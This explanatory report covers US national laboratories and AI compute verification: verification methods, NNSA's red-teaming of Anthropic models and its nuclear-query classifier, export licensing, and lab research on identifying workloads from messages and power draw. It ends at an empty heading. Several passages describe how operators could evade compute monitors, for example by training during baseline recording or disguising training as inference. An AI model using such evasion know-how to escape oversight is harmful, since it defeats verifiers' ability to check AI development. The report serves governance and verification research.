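# What US National Laboratories Have Done on Verifying AI Compute

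## The laboratories, their nonproliferation sponsors and the problem of checking AI compute

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns or sponsors 17 national laboratories. Three of them design the country's nuclear weapons, and scientists at those three and some of the others have also long worked on how one state can check that another is keeping a nuclear agreement. In recent years, researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence have proposed international agreements on AI that would need similar checking. Many of the proposals focus on AI compute, meaning the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. In AI compute verification, one party (the verifier) checks another party's (the prover's) claims about how much AI compute it has and what it uses it for. The proposed agreements do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance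 of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, describes the international proposals as being at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

### Who runs the laboratories and who pays them

A programme office in the department oversees each laboratory. The Office of Science, which funds basic research, oversees ten of the 17, according to its *Office of Science National Laboratories*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, oversees the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. The Congressional Research Service counts them among eight NNSA sites, alongside four production plants and the old Nevada test site.

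The National Academies' *MDV at the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (2021) describes monitoring, detection and verification (MDV) work at two laboratories besides those three. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory measures nuclear material at very low concentrations, which helps to verify compliance with the nuclear test ban. Oak Ridge specialises in the nuclear fuel cycle. Its isotope-production reactor and the adjacent processing plant serve as a national test bed, where researchers try to characterise a facility's operations by combining several kinds of outside signal with declared operating data. Of the laboratories' nuclear work, this is perhaps the most similar to monitoring a data centre, because both involve a declared activity inside a building and signals that leak out of it.

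Contractors, not federal employees, run nearly all the laboratories. Triad National Security, a company formed by the Battelle Memorial Institute, the University of California and Texas A&M University, runs Los Alamos under a contract that ends in October 2028 (Department of Energy, *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, 2026). The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces the arrangement to the Manhattan Project, whose managers used it to recruit leading scientists. The laboratories are legally federally funded research and development centers, which Gallo (2026) describes in a briefing for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Such a center works with its sponsoring agency long term, under renewable contracts of up to five years, and has access to government data that an ordinary contractor does not. In return, it must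 disclose its activities to the sponsor and may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

A project therefore normally starts with money from a programme office in Washington. Other clients can commission work through a Strategic Partnership Project if private facilities are unavailable and the work does not hinder DOE's own mission. The DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science* takes both conditions from the Atomic Energy Act. An AI governance institute that wanted a laboratory to test a power meter for data centres would presumably need this route. The laboratories also control some money themselves, for laboratory-directed research and development. The National Academies' *List of Findings and Recommendations*, from the same 2021 study, found that NNSA's nonproliferation research office relied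 on the laboratories to develop early ideas before it committed its own funds. If that pattern holds, a subject as new as AI compute would appear first in self-directed projects and staff papers, and later, if at all, in a programme budget.

That research office, DNN R&D, is part of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN), which pays for work to keep weapons-usable material, technology and expertise away from hostile states and terrorists, and to detect proliferation. DNN R&D pays laboratories and universities to develop sensors and analysis methods that detect foreign weapons work, movements of nuclear material and nuclear explosions. Another DNN programme, Nonproliferation and Arms Control (NPAC), pays for international safeguards, export controls, treaty verification and civil nuclear cooperation. The account that funds DNN also funds NNSA's Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation,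 which prepares for nuclear terrorism and accidents. For fiscal year 2027, NNSA requested $2.39 billion for this account, compared with $27.44 billion for the warhead stockpile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

Looking for an undeclared data centre resembles the work of DNN R&D, while checking one that a state has declared resembles the work of NPAC. DNN R&D develops ways to monitor foreign programmes "independently of treaties or agreements", meaning without the other side's help, according to *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Department of Energy's justification for its 2027 budget request. NPAC keeps the United States ready to negotiate and carry out agreements. In 2027, for instance, it plans to finish refurbishing a facility at the Pantex plant in Texas where specialists test ways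 of monitoring and verifying warheads. Even on nuclear matters, the National Academies found that DNN R&D and NPAC could coordinate better when a technology moves from early research towards use.

### What a verifier would have to check

Suppose that a state, under an agreement to report its large training runs, declares the following one. It used 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieved 40% of that on average, and the run lasted 90 days. The total is

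$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

These totals matter because some proposed agreements would cap them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use such a cap as a test case, reasoning that the size of a training run is a rough proxy for the risk from the resulting model. The declared run is well under a cap of, say, 10^26 operations. The same chips would exceed that cap if they ran for about 290 days, and about 32,000 chips would exceed it within the declared 90 days.

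An error in any one factor produces a proportional error in the total. If the building holds 12,000 chips and not 10,000, the state has 4.3 million chip-hours beyond the 21.6 million it declared for the 90 days, enough for another 6.2 × 10^24 operations at the same utilisation. To check the hours, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier test the entries, and shows that the chip-hours left over are too few for a violation. Utilisation is harder to check. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 chips would perform 3.9 × 10^25 operations over the same 90 days, and counting chips or hours would not reveal the difference.

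The verifier also has to know what kind of job, or workload, the chips were running, such as training a model or simulating the weather. A state near its cap has a reason to describe training as something else, such as inference (running a finished model for users).

Even if all of this proves accurate, the declaration could still be worthless if the state has an undeclared second site. That site need not be very large. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several facilities of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so two of them would match the example. They would therefore track chips through the narrow supply chain that produces them rather than rely on finding secret facilities.

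*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem in much the same way. The verifier must confirm that declared uses of compute are what the prover says they are, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. It must also rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. It must do all this without learning the contents of the models, data or code, which the prover will regard as commercial or state secrets.

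### Methods, and how far along they are

Researchers have proposed four families of verification methods. A verifier can measure a data centre's power draw or tap the cables between its chips, and infer from these signals what the chips are doing. It can rely on mechanisms in the chips, such as security features that log which code ran or report the chip's location. It can re-run samples of the declared computation on a small cluster that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Finally, it can send inspectors to count chips, install cameras and interview staff, and an AI system that both sides trust might one day inspect the prover's secrets and release only a verdict.

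Inspection by people is the closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart thought physical inspections could begin immediately if states granted access, while most other methods in their report needed years of research first. Nobody can say in advance how well interviews and whistleblower programmes would work because, as Baker and colleagues point out, that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Inspection by a trusted AI system isn't possible until suitable AI exists.

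Some chip security features are already common, but a verifier who relied on a chip to report its own location would need to be sure that no one had extracted the secret key it uses to sign the report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and privacy-preserving verification among the tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade".

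Re-running a small part of a run could detect falsification with relatively little compute. Repeating 1% of the example run would take 100 of the same chips another 90 days. If the prover had falsified 5% of the run's segments and the verifier re-ran 60 segments picked at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. But the calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because a prover could design code and data to fool the check. The trusted cluster is also a difficulty, "a tall order" according to Scher and Thiergart.

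External metering has advanced fastest in 2026, but only in bench tests. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the supply cable of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other work. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which the chip was training, including training disguised in any of five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

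This is better than earlier classifiers did against some disguises. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp, also using supply current, separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using readings from the chip's own sensors. Both classifiers did much worse against certain unfamiliar disguises, with detection rates as low as 48% and 43% respectively. Gargiulo and Kulp brought theirs back up to at least 98% by adding another test. Researchers, some of them at DOE laboratories, had already identified supercomputer jobs by their power signatures, but they assumed that the operator was not trying to hide anything.

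The new check has its own weakness. An operator who runs some training while the verifier records permitted work can keep the monitor from detecting disguised training. Adding 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold cut detection of one disguised run to zero, and the monitor would have raised no alarm on permitted work to warn the verifier.

Kimpson also tested only one chip, while the example has 10,000. The model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the experiment did not include an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector. More important, any training counted as a violation in that experiment. In the example, the state has declared a training run, and the verifier has to tell that run from a different one, which looks considerably harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted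 Processors* (2026) partly addresses the problem of scale by describing a method for recording a cluster's network traffic as raw evidence of what it computed, but it does not cover undeclared sites.

The technical methods remain research projects. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip-based and the external methods until there is substantial progress. They name AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as examples of who might fund that progress, but not DOE.

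### Why people look to the weapons laboratories

The laboratories are relevant to checking AI compute because of their record in nuclear verification. According to the National Academies, which relied partly on information from the laboratories, Livermore experts served on United Nations and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) teams in Iraq and North Korea and contributed to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran; Los Alamos has provided specialised training for IAEA safeguards for over 50 years; and Sandia develops tags and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with an item under a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the main obstacles to checking large AI training runs through mechanisms in the chips (secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent) with their nuclear counterparts. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear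 energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failure, and all of them grew out of weaker ones, including an IAEA system built around declared facilities that repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker concludes that the obstacles for AI would be no greater than those states have managed before if someone first develops private, secure and affordable ways to inspect AI hardware, and if states set up a limited system early that they can expand when the political will arrives.

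It is less clear how much of the laboratories' skill would carry over to AI compute. A good part of what they know concerns radiation, which chips do not emit. Baker notes that radiation makes uranium and plutonium unusually easy to track. The laboratories' seals, inspection procedures and experience of protecting secrets during visits seem more transferable, but even in these areas the nuclear work is unfinished. The nearest counterpart to checking a secret training run is confirming that an object is a warhead without learning its design. For this, specialists want an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement and releases only a yes or a no. In 2021 the National Academies judged that practical techniques for confirming warheads, especially those with trusted information barriers, were "not yet mature".

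## What counts as work on verifying AI compute, tested on three NNSA activities

DOE and NNSA often write about AI, and they use some of the same terms as work on verification. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says that NPAC "safeguards America's emerging technologies", including AI. In arms control, safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that states have not diverted nuclear material. Here the word has its everyday meaning, since NPAC tries to keep American technology out of rivals' hands. A search of the laboratories' output for "AI" together with "safeguards" or "monitoring" will turn up passages like this one, so it helps to define in advance what counts as work on verifying AI compute.

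### Three tests and a scale

To count as work on verifying AI compute, an activity must pass three tests. Its object must be AI compute or the development of AI models, not nuclear material. Its aim must be to check another party's claim, which can be explicit, such as a declaration that a site holds 10,000 chips, or implicit, such as a state's promise to stay under a training cap. Its output must be a method, measurement or design that a verifier could use.

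Kimpson's detector for disguised training passes all three tests. Buying an AI supercomputer passes only the object test. A workshop on AI treaties passes the object and aim tests, but usually produces nothing that a verifier could use in a data centre.

The workshop is still worth recording because it shows that laboratory staff have taken an interest. The scale below therefore includes every activity that passes the object and aim tests, and the output test separates the technical work from the rest.

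| Level | What counts | Where a public trace would normally appear |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | An official or staff member names the problem | Speeches, newsletters, strategy documents |
| Policy paper | Staff analyse whether or how states could verify an AI agreement | Laboratory websites, journals |
| Meeting | Staff host or attend a discussion of the problem | Agendas and participant lists, often nothing |
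| Technical study | Staff take measurements or work through a design | Technical reports, conference papers |
| Funded programme | A sponsor pays for the work under its own heading | Budget justifications |
| Prototype | Staff build a device or program and try it on real hardware | Technical reports, demonstrations |

The levels run roughly from least to most expensive and are a poor guide to quality. A careful study by two people could be more useful to a verifier than a large programme that has not yet reported results. Work does not have to move through the levels in order, because laboratories can fund early studies themselves.

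### AI that looks for nuclear weapons work

DNN R&D, the nonproliferation research office, uses AI to look for other countries' nuclear weapons activities. It plans to organise the data from its programmes in 2027 so that the laboratories can train AI models to detect, locate and characterise such activities. It also wants to use AI models to find events of interest faster in the seismic and radionuclide data that could reveal a nuclear test.

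Sheffield writes in a set of NNSA slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for AI-Enhanced Decision Making in Nuclear Proliferation Detection*, that these tools are meant to help analysts determine or verify where a facility is and what happens there, early enough to give the government a choice of responses. The analysts' data are sparse and noisy, and come from many sources, places and times. The other side may also be trying to mislead them. Their task is made easier by the limited number of pathways to a weapon and by specialists' good understanding of some of the processes.

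NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the newsletter of its nonproliferation office, describes one of these systems, Idaho National Laboratory's "digital twins" of nuclear reactors. A digital twin is a virtual replica that combines near real-time data from a reactor with a simulation and machine learning. The researchers first use the twin to work out "proliferation pathways", the ways someone could remove nuclear material from that reactor design. This tells them what to monitor and where to put sensors and detectors. Once the reactor is running, the twin receives its data and uses machine learning to look for anomalies that may indicate someone is removing material.

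The team wants designers to use the twin before construction because adding monitoring later is expensive. Elsewhere in the same issue, NNSA staff estimate that drilling one hole in a nuclear facility's wall for an IAEA camera could cost over $100,000.

Idaho built its first twin in 2023 with Idaho State University, for a research reactor with a power of about 5 watts. With money from DNN R&D, it has since moved on to a larger research reactor and a microreactor prototype, and it is working towards a 5-megawatt prototype. It also plans to integrate the twin with an advanced reactor that an American company is due to deploy at the laboratory. Idaho has publicly shown that it can build the twins, but it has shown much less about how reliably they would detect theft, and the newsletter gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

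The project fails the object test because it concerns reactors and nuclear material. It passes the aim test, at least where a state has declared that its material stays in peaceful use and inspectors want to confirm it. DNN R&D's search for foreign weapons programmes fits the aim test less well, because analysts carry it out whether or not the other side has claimed anything. The project passes the output test for reactors, but a reactor twin would be no use in a data centre.

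The approach could carry over to AI compute, even though the product would not. A verifier could model a declared data centre, predict the power draw, heat and network traffic that the declared workload should produce, and investigate when the readings differ. Listing the ways to cheat before choosing sensor positions would make as much sense for chips as for fuel. But a data centre operator can rewrite the software until a forbidden job resembles a permitted one, whereas a reactor operator cannot change how neutrons behave. Diverting nuclear material also leaves a shortfall that an inspector can find months later by measuring what remains. A chip that spent last week on undeclared training looks the same as one that did not, so the verifier has to catch the violation while it happens or rely on records that the operator cannot alter.

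### Testing commercial models for nuclear risk

NNSA also tests commercial AI models. According to *AI*, a Department of Energy (DOE) web page on its national security work, NNSA leads the US government's testing of frontier models (the most capable ones) for nuclear and radiological risk, and DOE coordinates government-wide assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. This work is easier to confuse with AI compute verification than reactor monitoring is, because it involves examining AI.

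The best-documented case is NNSA's work with the developer Anthropic. NNSA began assessing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear proliferation risk in April 2024. Its staff spent a year red teaming the models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to get dangerous answers from them. The two organisations then built a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations, to separate worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to 21 August 2025.

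NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified knowledge of which questions matter, and Anthropic could not show NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic says this was harder to deal with than the technical work. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level that let it share them with Anthropic, whose staff turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic started from example prompts that NNSA supplied and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the right labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

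In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If there were no false alarms, every error was a missed query, so the share *h* of concerning prompts follows from

$$0.052\,h = 0.038, \quad h \approx 0.73.$$

About three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. If the figures come from a set of just over 300, only about 80 were benign, and finding no false positives among 80 prompts is weak evidence that the false-positive rate is low. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations would still flag none of the 80 about one time in 20.

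This matters because real traffic has the opposite mix. Suppose that 10,000 people ask about nuclear subjects and ten of them are seeking help with a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of those, but with a false-alarm rate of 1% it would also flag about 100 people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to a percentage of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of them. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know that it was running. Anthropic has published its judgement that the classifier performed well, but no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

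This work meets the criterion for object if one reads "AI development" broadly. Baker and colleagues include the properties of models among the things a verifier might have to confirm, and an agreement could forbid models that help with weapons design. However, a verifier cannot tell from a finished model's answers how many chips trained it or where they are. The work fails the criterion for aim because NNSA was measuring a risk with the developer's help, and Anthropic had made no declaration for NNSA to confirm or refute. As for output, the test prompts and scoring procedure could help check a rule about what models may do, but not a limit on compute.

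Some of the experience would still be useful to a verifier of AI compute. NNSA had to decide how much classified knowledge to show a private company, and the artificial prompts let both sides test the classifier without showing each other their files. A verifier would face a similar problem with the operator's models and code. It would also have to handle false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours on a single chip, and at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour.

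The Anthropic case offers less guidance on dealing with an operator who cheats. Anthropic built the classifier, ran it and reported the results. Its account doesn't describe any way for NNSA to confirm that the classifier in use was the version NNSA had helped to test, or that it was running at all. Partners can reasonably do without such a check, but the lack of one would be the main problem to solve between rival states.

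#### Where the testing stands in 2026

NNSA intends to continue this work. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy assigns a subprogramme called Nuclear Threat Science to lead work on how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The subprogramme plans to develop a framework for assessing how improvements in open-source and proprietary AI models add to adversaries' nuclear capabilities, and to retain nuclear experts who can evaluate frontier models quickly. It also wants to study what an adversary could do by combining AI tools with publicly available computer codes.

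Nuclear Threat Science belongs to NNSA's counterterrorism office, not to NPAC. The Future of Life Institute's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)*, a profile based on the 2025 budget, already places AI red teaming there. So the people at NNSA who know AI models best work in a different organisation from those who prepare for inspections. The two groups may well talk to each other, but the budget request describes no joint AI project.

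It is less clear whether Anthropic still uses the classifier. In a later announcement about working with DOE on AI for science, Anthropic lists it among "past projects", but that could mean only that the two have finished building it.

Meanwhile the government has set up wider testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. By early August the administration had settled the details of tests that measure models' hacking capabilities, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes NNSA's nuclear testing. Relations with Anthropic also became strained. Ten days after the order, the administration told the company to keep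 foreign nationals from using its newest models, and in response Anthropic disabled the models for everyone.

None of this brings the government closer to checking compute. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier development. Tools for confirming that a developer had slowed down would meet the criteria for object and aim, but a test of whether a model can hack into a network would not.

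### Export licences for chips

Export licensing comes closer to AI compute because the goods can include AI chips. It also involves a claim, because a company applying for a licence tells the government who will receive the goods and what they are for.

NNSA has some licensing authority of its own, which covers nuclear imports and exports. According to slides by Sandia National Laboratories, NPAC controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance under a regulation known as Part 810, while NNSA's Office of Defense Programs handles imports and exports related to nuclear weapons. Advanced chips, however, fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department runs. A rule the department published in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) gives chip factories clear tests for confirming that a chip stays below the controlled performance levels, directs them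 to vet new customers, and improves the reporting of sales to newer customers, where the risk of diversion is higher.

NNSA is a reviewer in that system. By law, DOE examines licence applications for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) for signs that the goods could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. NPAC does this with the laboratories' help and shares its analysis with the departments of Commerce, State and War (formerly Defense). It expects to provide roughly 10,000 technical reviews of applications in 2027, or about 40 every working day, so most of them must be desk reviews.

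These reviews have traditionally covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. NNSA says that NPAC and the laboratories are now "expanding focus" to technologies that matter for national security more generally, such as microelectronics. NPAC is setting up a Microelectronics Export Controls Lab, in which laboratory staff will identify important semiconductor technologies early so that licensing officials can consider new or updated controls. In a second programme, several laboratories will help write rules for quantum computing, hypersonic systems and advanced manufacturing. NPAC also gives data analysis and technical support to enforcement agencies that try to stop goods being diverted through countries with weaker export controls.

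NNSA therefore probably reviews some applications for advanced AI chips, since these are dual-use goods and its microelectronics reviews are growing. But neither the 2027 budget justification nor the summer 2026 newsletter mentions AI chips as part of its caseload or gives a number for them. As of October 2026, neither document shows NNSA checking where exported chips are or what they are running. The closest activity is its support for enforcement agencies, which NNSA describes as help with preventing illicit purchases and diversion, without mentioning inspections of a buyer's data centre.

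Licence review passes the object test when the goods are AI chips. It passes the aim test only in part, because a reviewer judges whether the applicant's account is plausible before the goods leave the country, whereas a verifier would want to know what happened afterwards. For example, a buyer could receive 5,000 chips for a weather centre, as declared, and start training a language model on them a month later. Licence review fails the output test because it produces advice on an application or a proposal for a new control, neither of which can be used to measure anything at the buyer's site.

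Even so, this may be the most useful of the three activities for tracing chips through the supply chain, which Scher and Thiergart recommend. Tracing requires people who know which factories make which chips and how buyers disguise a purchase, and NPAC is building up both kinds of knowledge. Suppose manufacturers record selling 100,000 advanced chips to a country whose declared sites hold 80,000. The missing 20,000 would be enough for four secret facilities of the size that worries Scher and Thiergart. An analyst with good sales records could notice the gap without entering the country. Stolen, scrapped and resold chips would make the count less certain, as would any chips the country makes itself.

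### How to read silence

The laboratories do a large part of their work in secret. NNSA plans to evaluate AI models "at appropriate classification levels", and some of the results will presumably never be published. Classified or restricted work on AI compute would also leave no public trace. Outsiders who find no public record of such work can therefore report at most that they found none, and where and when they looked. They can't conclude that the laboratories have done nothing.

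Government tests of AI models can leave little public record. US intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems, and it identified vulnerabilities within hours, according to an unnamed official cited in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The National Security Agency and Anthropic declined to comment. The report followed a senator's brief mention of the tests at a banking committee hearing. Without that mention, a search of public documents that month might well have found nothing. The federal framework for testing models allows the same secrecy, because neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, as CBS News notes.

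Silence is still evidence, and its weight depends on how visible the work would have been. Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that a project exists, and *t* the probability that an existing project would appear in the documents searched. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)}.$$

If *p* is 20% and an unclassified programme with its own budget has an 80% chance of appearing in a budget justification, finding no sign of it would lower the probability to about 5%. If a classified study has a 5% chance of appearing, the same search would lower the probability only to about 19%. The inputs are invented, but the contrast should hold for any reasonable choice. Budget documents can reveal quite a lot about open programmes, but very little about classified studies or a conversation between two laboratory employees and an AI governance researcher.

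### What DNN's 2027 request and newsletter contain

As of October 2026, the programme descriptions in DNN's 2027 budget justification and the summer 2026 issue of *DNN Sentinel* include no project on verifying AI compute or AI development. This finding covers only those two documents, so DNN's strategic plans, its 2026 budget justification or other issues of the newsletter could describe one.

The budget justification is the more informative of the two, because a programme of any size would need money. Its monitoring and verification plans cover nuclear warheads, the production of fissile material, chemical weapons and the state of Iran's nuclear programme after the recent fighting. AI appears elsewhere in the request, as a tool for analysts, a technology to protect and a possible help to proliferators. The lack of an article on AI agreements in the newsletter is weaker evidence, because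 each issue has a theme and this one's was how nonproliferation work supports the American nuclear industry.

Congress does not seem to be pressing for such work either, at least in the hearings on the 2027 request. The only verification issue that the Congressional Research Service highlights from those hearings is what NNSA could contribute to monitoring Iran. Members also discussed proposed cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff.

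Two passages in the justification are broad enough to cover a small project on verifying AI compute. NPAC says it will develop approaches to "new strategic stability challenges" that need innovative monitoring, and gives as examples novel weapon systems, nuclear-weapon-free zones and possible arms control with Russia, China or others. DNN also plans assessments of emerging nuclear technologies and "other emerging strategic risks". Neither passage names AI compute, so neither reaches the lowest level of the scale. But a few laboratory staff could work on the subject for some months under either heading without the budget request showing it.

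## Laboratory research on identifying what a computer is running

A supercomputer centre faces a small version of the verification problem. Scientists who apply for computing time state which programs they expect to run, and the centre has to decide whether to believe them. Program names are little help, because users can rename files and many leave them as "a.out", the compiler's default. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) mentions a 2014 case in which researchers used a supercomputer owned by the National Science Foundation to mine cryptocurrency.

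Starting in 2010, Sean Peisert and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) looked for ways to tell what users were really running. A group at Oak Ridge later worked on a similar problem in order to save electricity. Both groups did workload classification, which means using signals such as network traffic or power draw to infer what kind of job a computer is running. Most of the experiments are about ten years old and used scientific programs, not AI training.

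### Recognising a program by its messages

A large scientific program divides its work among many processors, which exchange data through a standard called the Message Passing Interface (MPI). The pattern of messages depends on the mathematics the program uses. In a simulation that divides space into a grid, for example, each processor mostly exchanges data with the processors handling neighbouring parts of the grid. Monitoring software at Berkeley Lab's computing centre already logged the number of these messages and their type, size, sender and receiver to help users improve performance.

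In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) used the logs to ask whether a job resembled what the user normally ran, what the user had applied to run, or something the machine was not supposed to run. Peisert's slides (2016) give classified work as an example of prohibited work.

The 2010 data covered twelve test cases, some of which were the same program with different settings. Peisert trained four learning methods, mostly on runs with 64 processors, and tested them on runs with 256. In the first attempt, each row of data described one processor, including figures such as the share of other processors it sent messages to. The results were poor, and none of the methods recognised the astrophysics program Cactus. In the second, each run had a single row of twelve numbers. Six described either processor 0, which usually coordinates the others, or processor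 1, which resembles the rest, and the other six were averages for the whole run. Two of the methods then identified eight of the nine test runs whose programs had appeared in training. Those nine runs came from only seven programs, and Peisert, who called the work preliminary, thought validating it would take tens or even hundreds of logs.

Two years later, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012) described a larger test in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*. They collected 1,681 logs from 29 scientific programs, which ran on between one and 16,384 processors. They turned each logged call into a row of numbers giving its type, size, sender, receiver and how often it was repeated. They kept 5% of the data, balanced so that every program had equal weight, and trained three kinds of classifier. The best was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that are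 each trained on a different random part of the data and combined by vote.

The random forest had an F1 score of 88.3%. F1 combines precision, the share of calls labelled as a given program that came from it, and recall, the share of that program's calls that the classifier found. A simpler method that ignored correlations between the numbers scored 80.7%.

The classifier mostly confused similar programs. PARATEC, a materials science program, was the hardest to recognise, with a recall of 63.1%. The classifier attributed about 11% of the PARATEC calls it missed to VASP, another materials science program. Whalen and colleagues therefore expected better results from a classifier that named only the type of computation, such as sparse linear algebra or the simulation of many interacting particles. A verifier would also care more about the type of job than the exact program. But classifying by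 type would help a verifier only if AI training had a distinctive pattern, and some scientific programs also make heavy use of dense matrix arithmetic.

The 88.3% measures performance on individual message calls, so it doesn't estimate how often the classifier would name a new job correctly. A centre could pool thousands of calls from one job, which should improve on that figure. But calls from the same run probably appeared in both the training and test data, which makes the test easier than recognising a run the classifier has never seen.

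DOE's Office of Science funded the project that produced the 2010 report, according to Berkeley Lab's *A Mathematical and Data-Driven Approach to Intrusion Detection for High-Performance Computing*. Whalen and colleagues acknowledge funding from DOE and the Department of Homeland Security.

### Recognising a program by its power draw

Message logs come from software on the computer being monitored, so a verifier who distrusts the computer would have to distrust the logs too. But a power sensor can sit outside the computer. Bogdan Copos, then a graduate researcher at Berkeley Lab and the University of California, Davis, tried power sensing with Peisert between 2015 and 2017, and they published the results in 2020. The Laboratory for Telecommunication Sciences, a federal research laboratory, sponsored the work.

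The researchers connected a single sensor, designed for the electricity grid, to the power supply of a rack of 36 computers. The sensor sampled the current 30,720 times a second and stored 120 summary readings a second. The researchers then ran twelve benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each with nothing else running on the rack. They discarded runs shorter than 32 seconds, which left ten programs.

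To turn each recording into numbers that a classifier could compare, Copos and Peisert cut it into two-second windows of 240 readings and calculated 24 values for each window. These included the maximum, the standard deviation, how closely the signal matched itself a moment later, and wavelet coefficients, which capture brief fluctuations. They then combined four consecutive windows into a set of 96 values describing eight seconds of activity, and trained a random forest on these sets, each labeled with the program that produced it. They held back a third of the data in each round of testing.

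Short windows are useful because they keep the classifier from depending on how long a program runs. Most programs read input, calculate and write output, and may repeat these phases many times. A window of calculation should look much the same however many times the program repeats them.

The results varied enormously between programs:

| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MINIFE | 100% | 100% |
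| BT | 94% | 97% |
| LU | 89% | 100% |
| SP | 94% | 84% |
| MG | 100% | 55% |
| EP | 51% | 76% |
| CG | 50% | 3% |
| IS | 17% | 100% |

The three programs with perfect scores were demanding and drew a lot of current. EP drew a nearly constant current with no pattern to recognise, and the classifier often confused it with CG. The classifier found every run of IS, a sorting program, but its precision for IS was so low because it also labelled parts of most of the other programs as IS.

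A rack normally runs several jobs at once. To simulate this, Copos and Peisert added recordings together, starting the second at a random point in the first. Accuracy fell as they added more programs, though the classifier still identified MINIFE among ten others with about 93% precision and recall. The paper's summary reports precision of "up to 97%" and recall of 95% in such conditions, but these figures are for the programs easiest to recognise. Adding recordings is reasonable because electrical loads add up, but it leaves out any slowdown from jobs sharing a network.

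Berkeley Lab offers the technique to industry for spotting unauthorised use of computers, including in data centres like those of Amazon and Google. The lab lists a "low risk of detection" among the technique's advantages. The same group has used machine learning to detect the code running on industrial controllers, according to Berkeley Lab's *Inferring Computing Activity Using Physical Sensors*.

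#### Oak Ridge's power signatures

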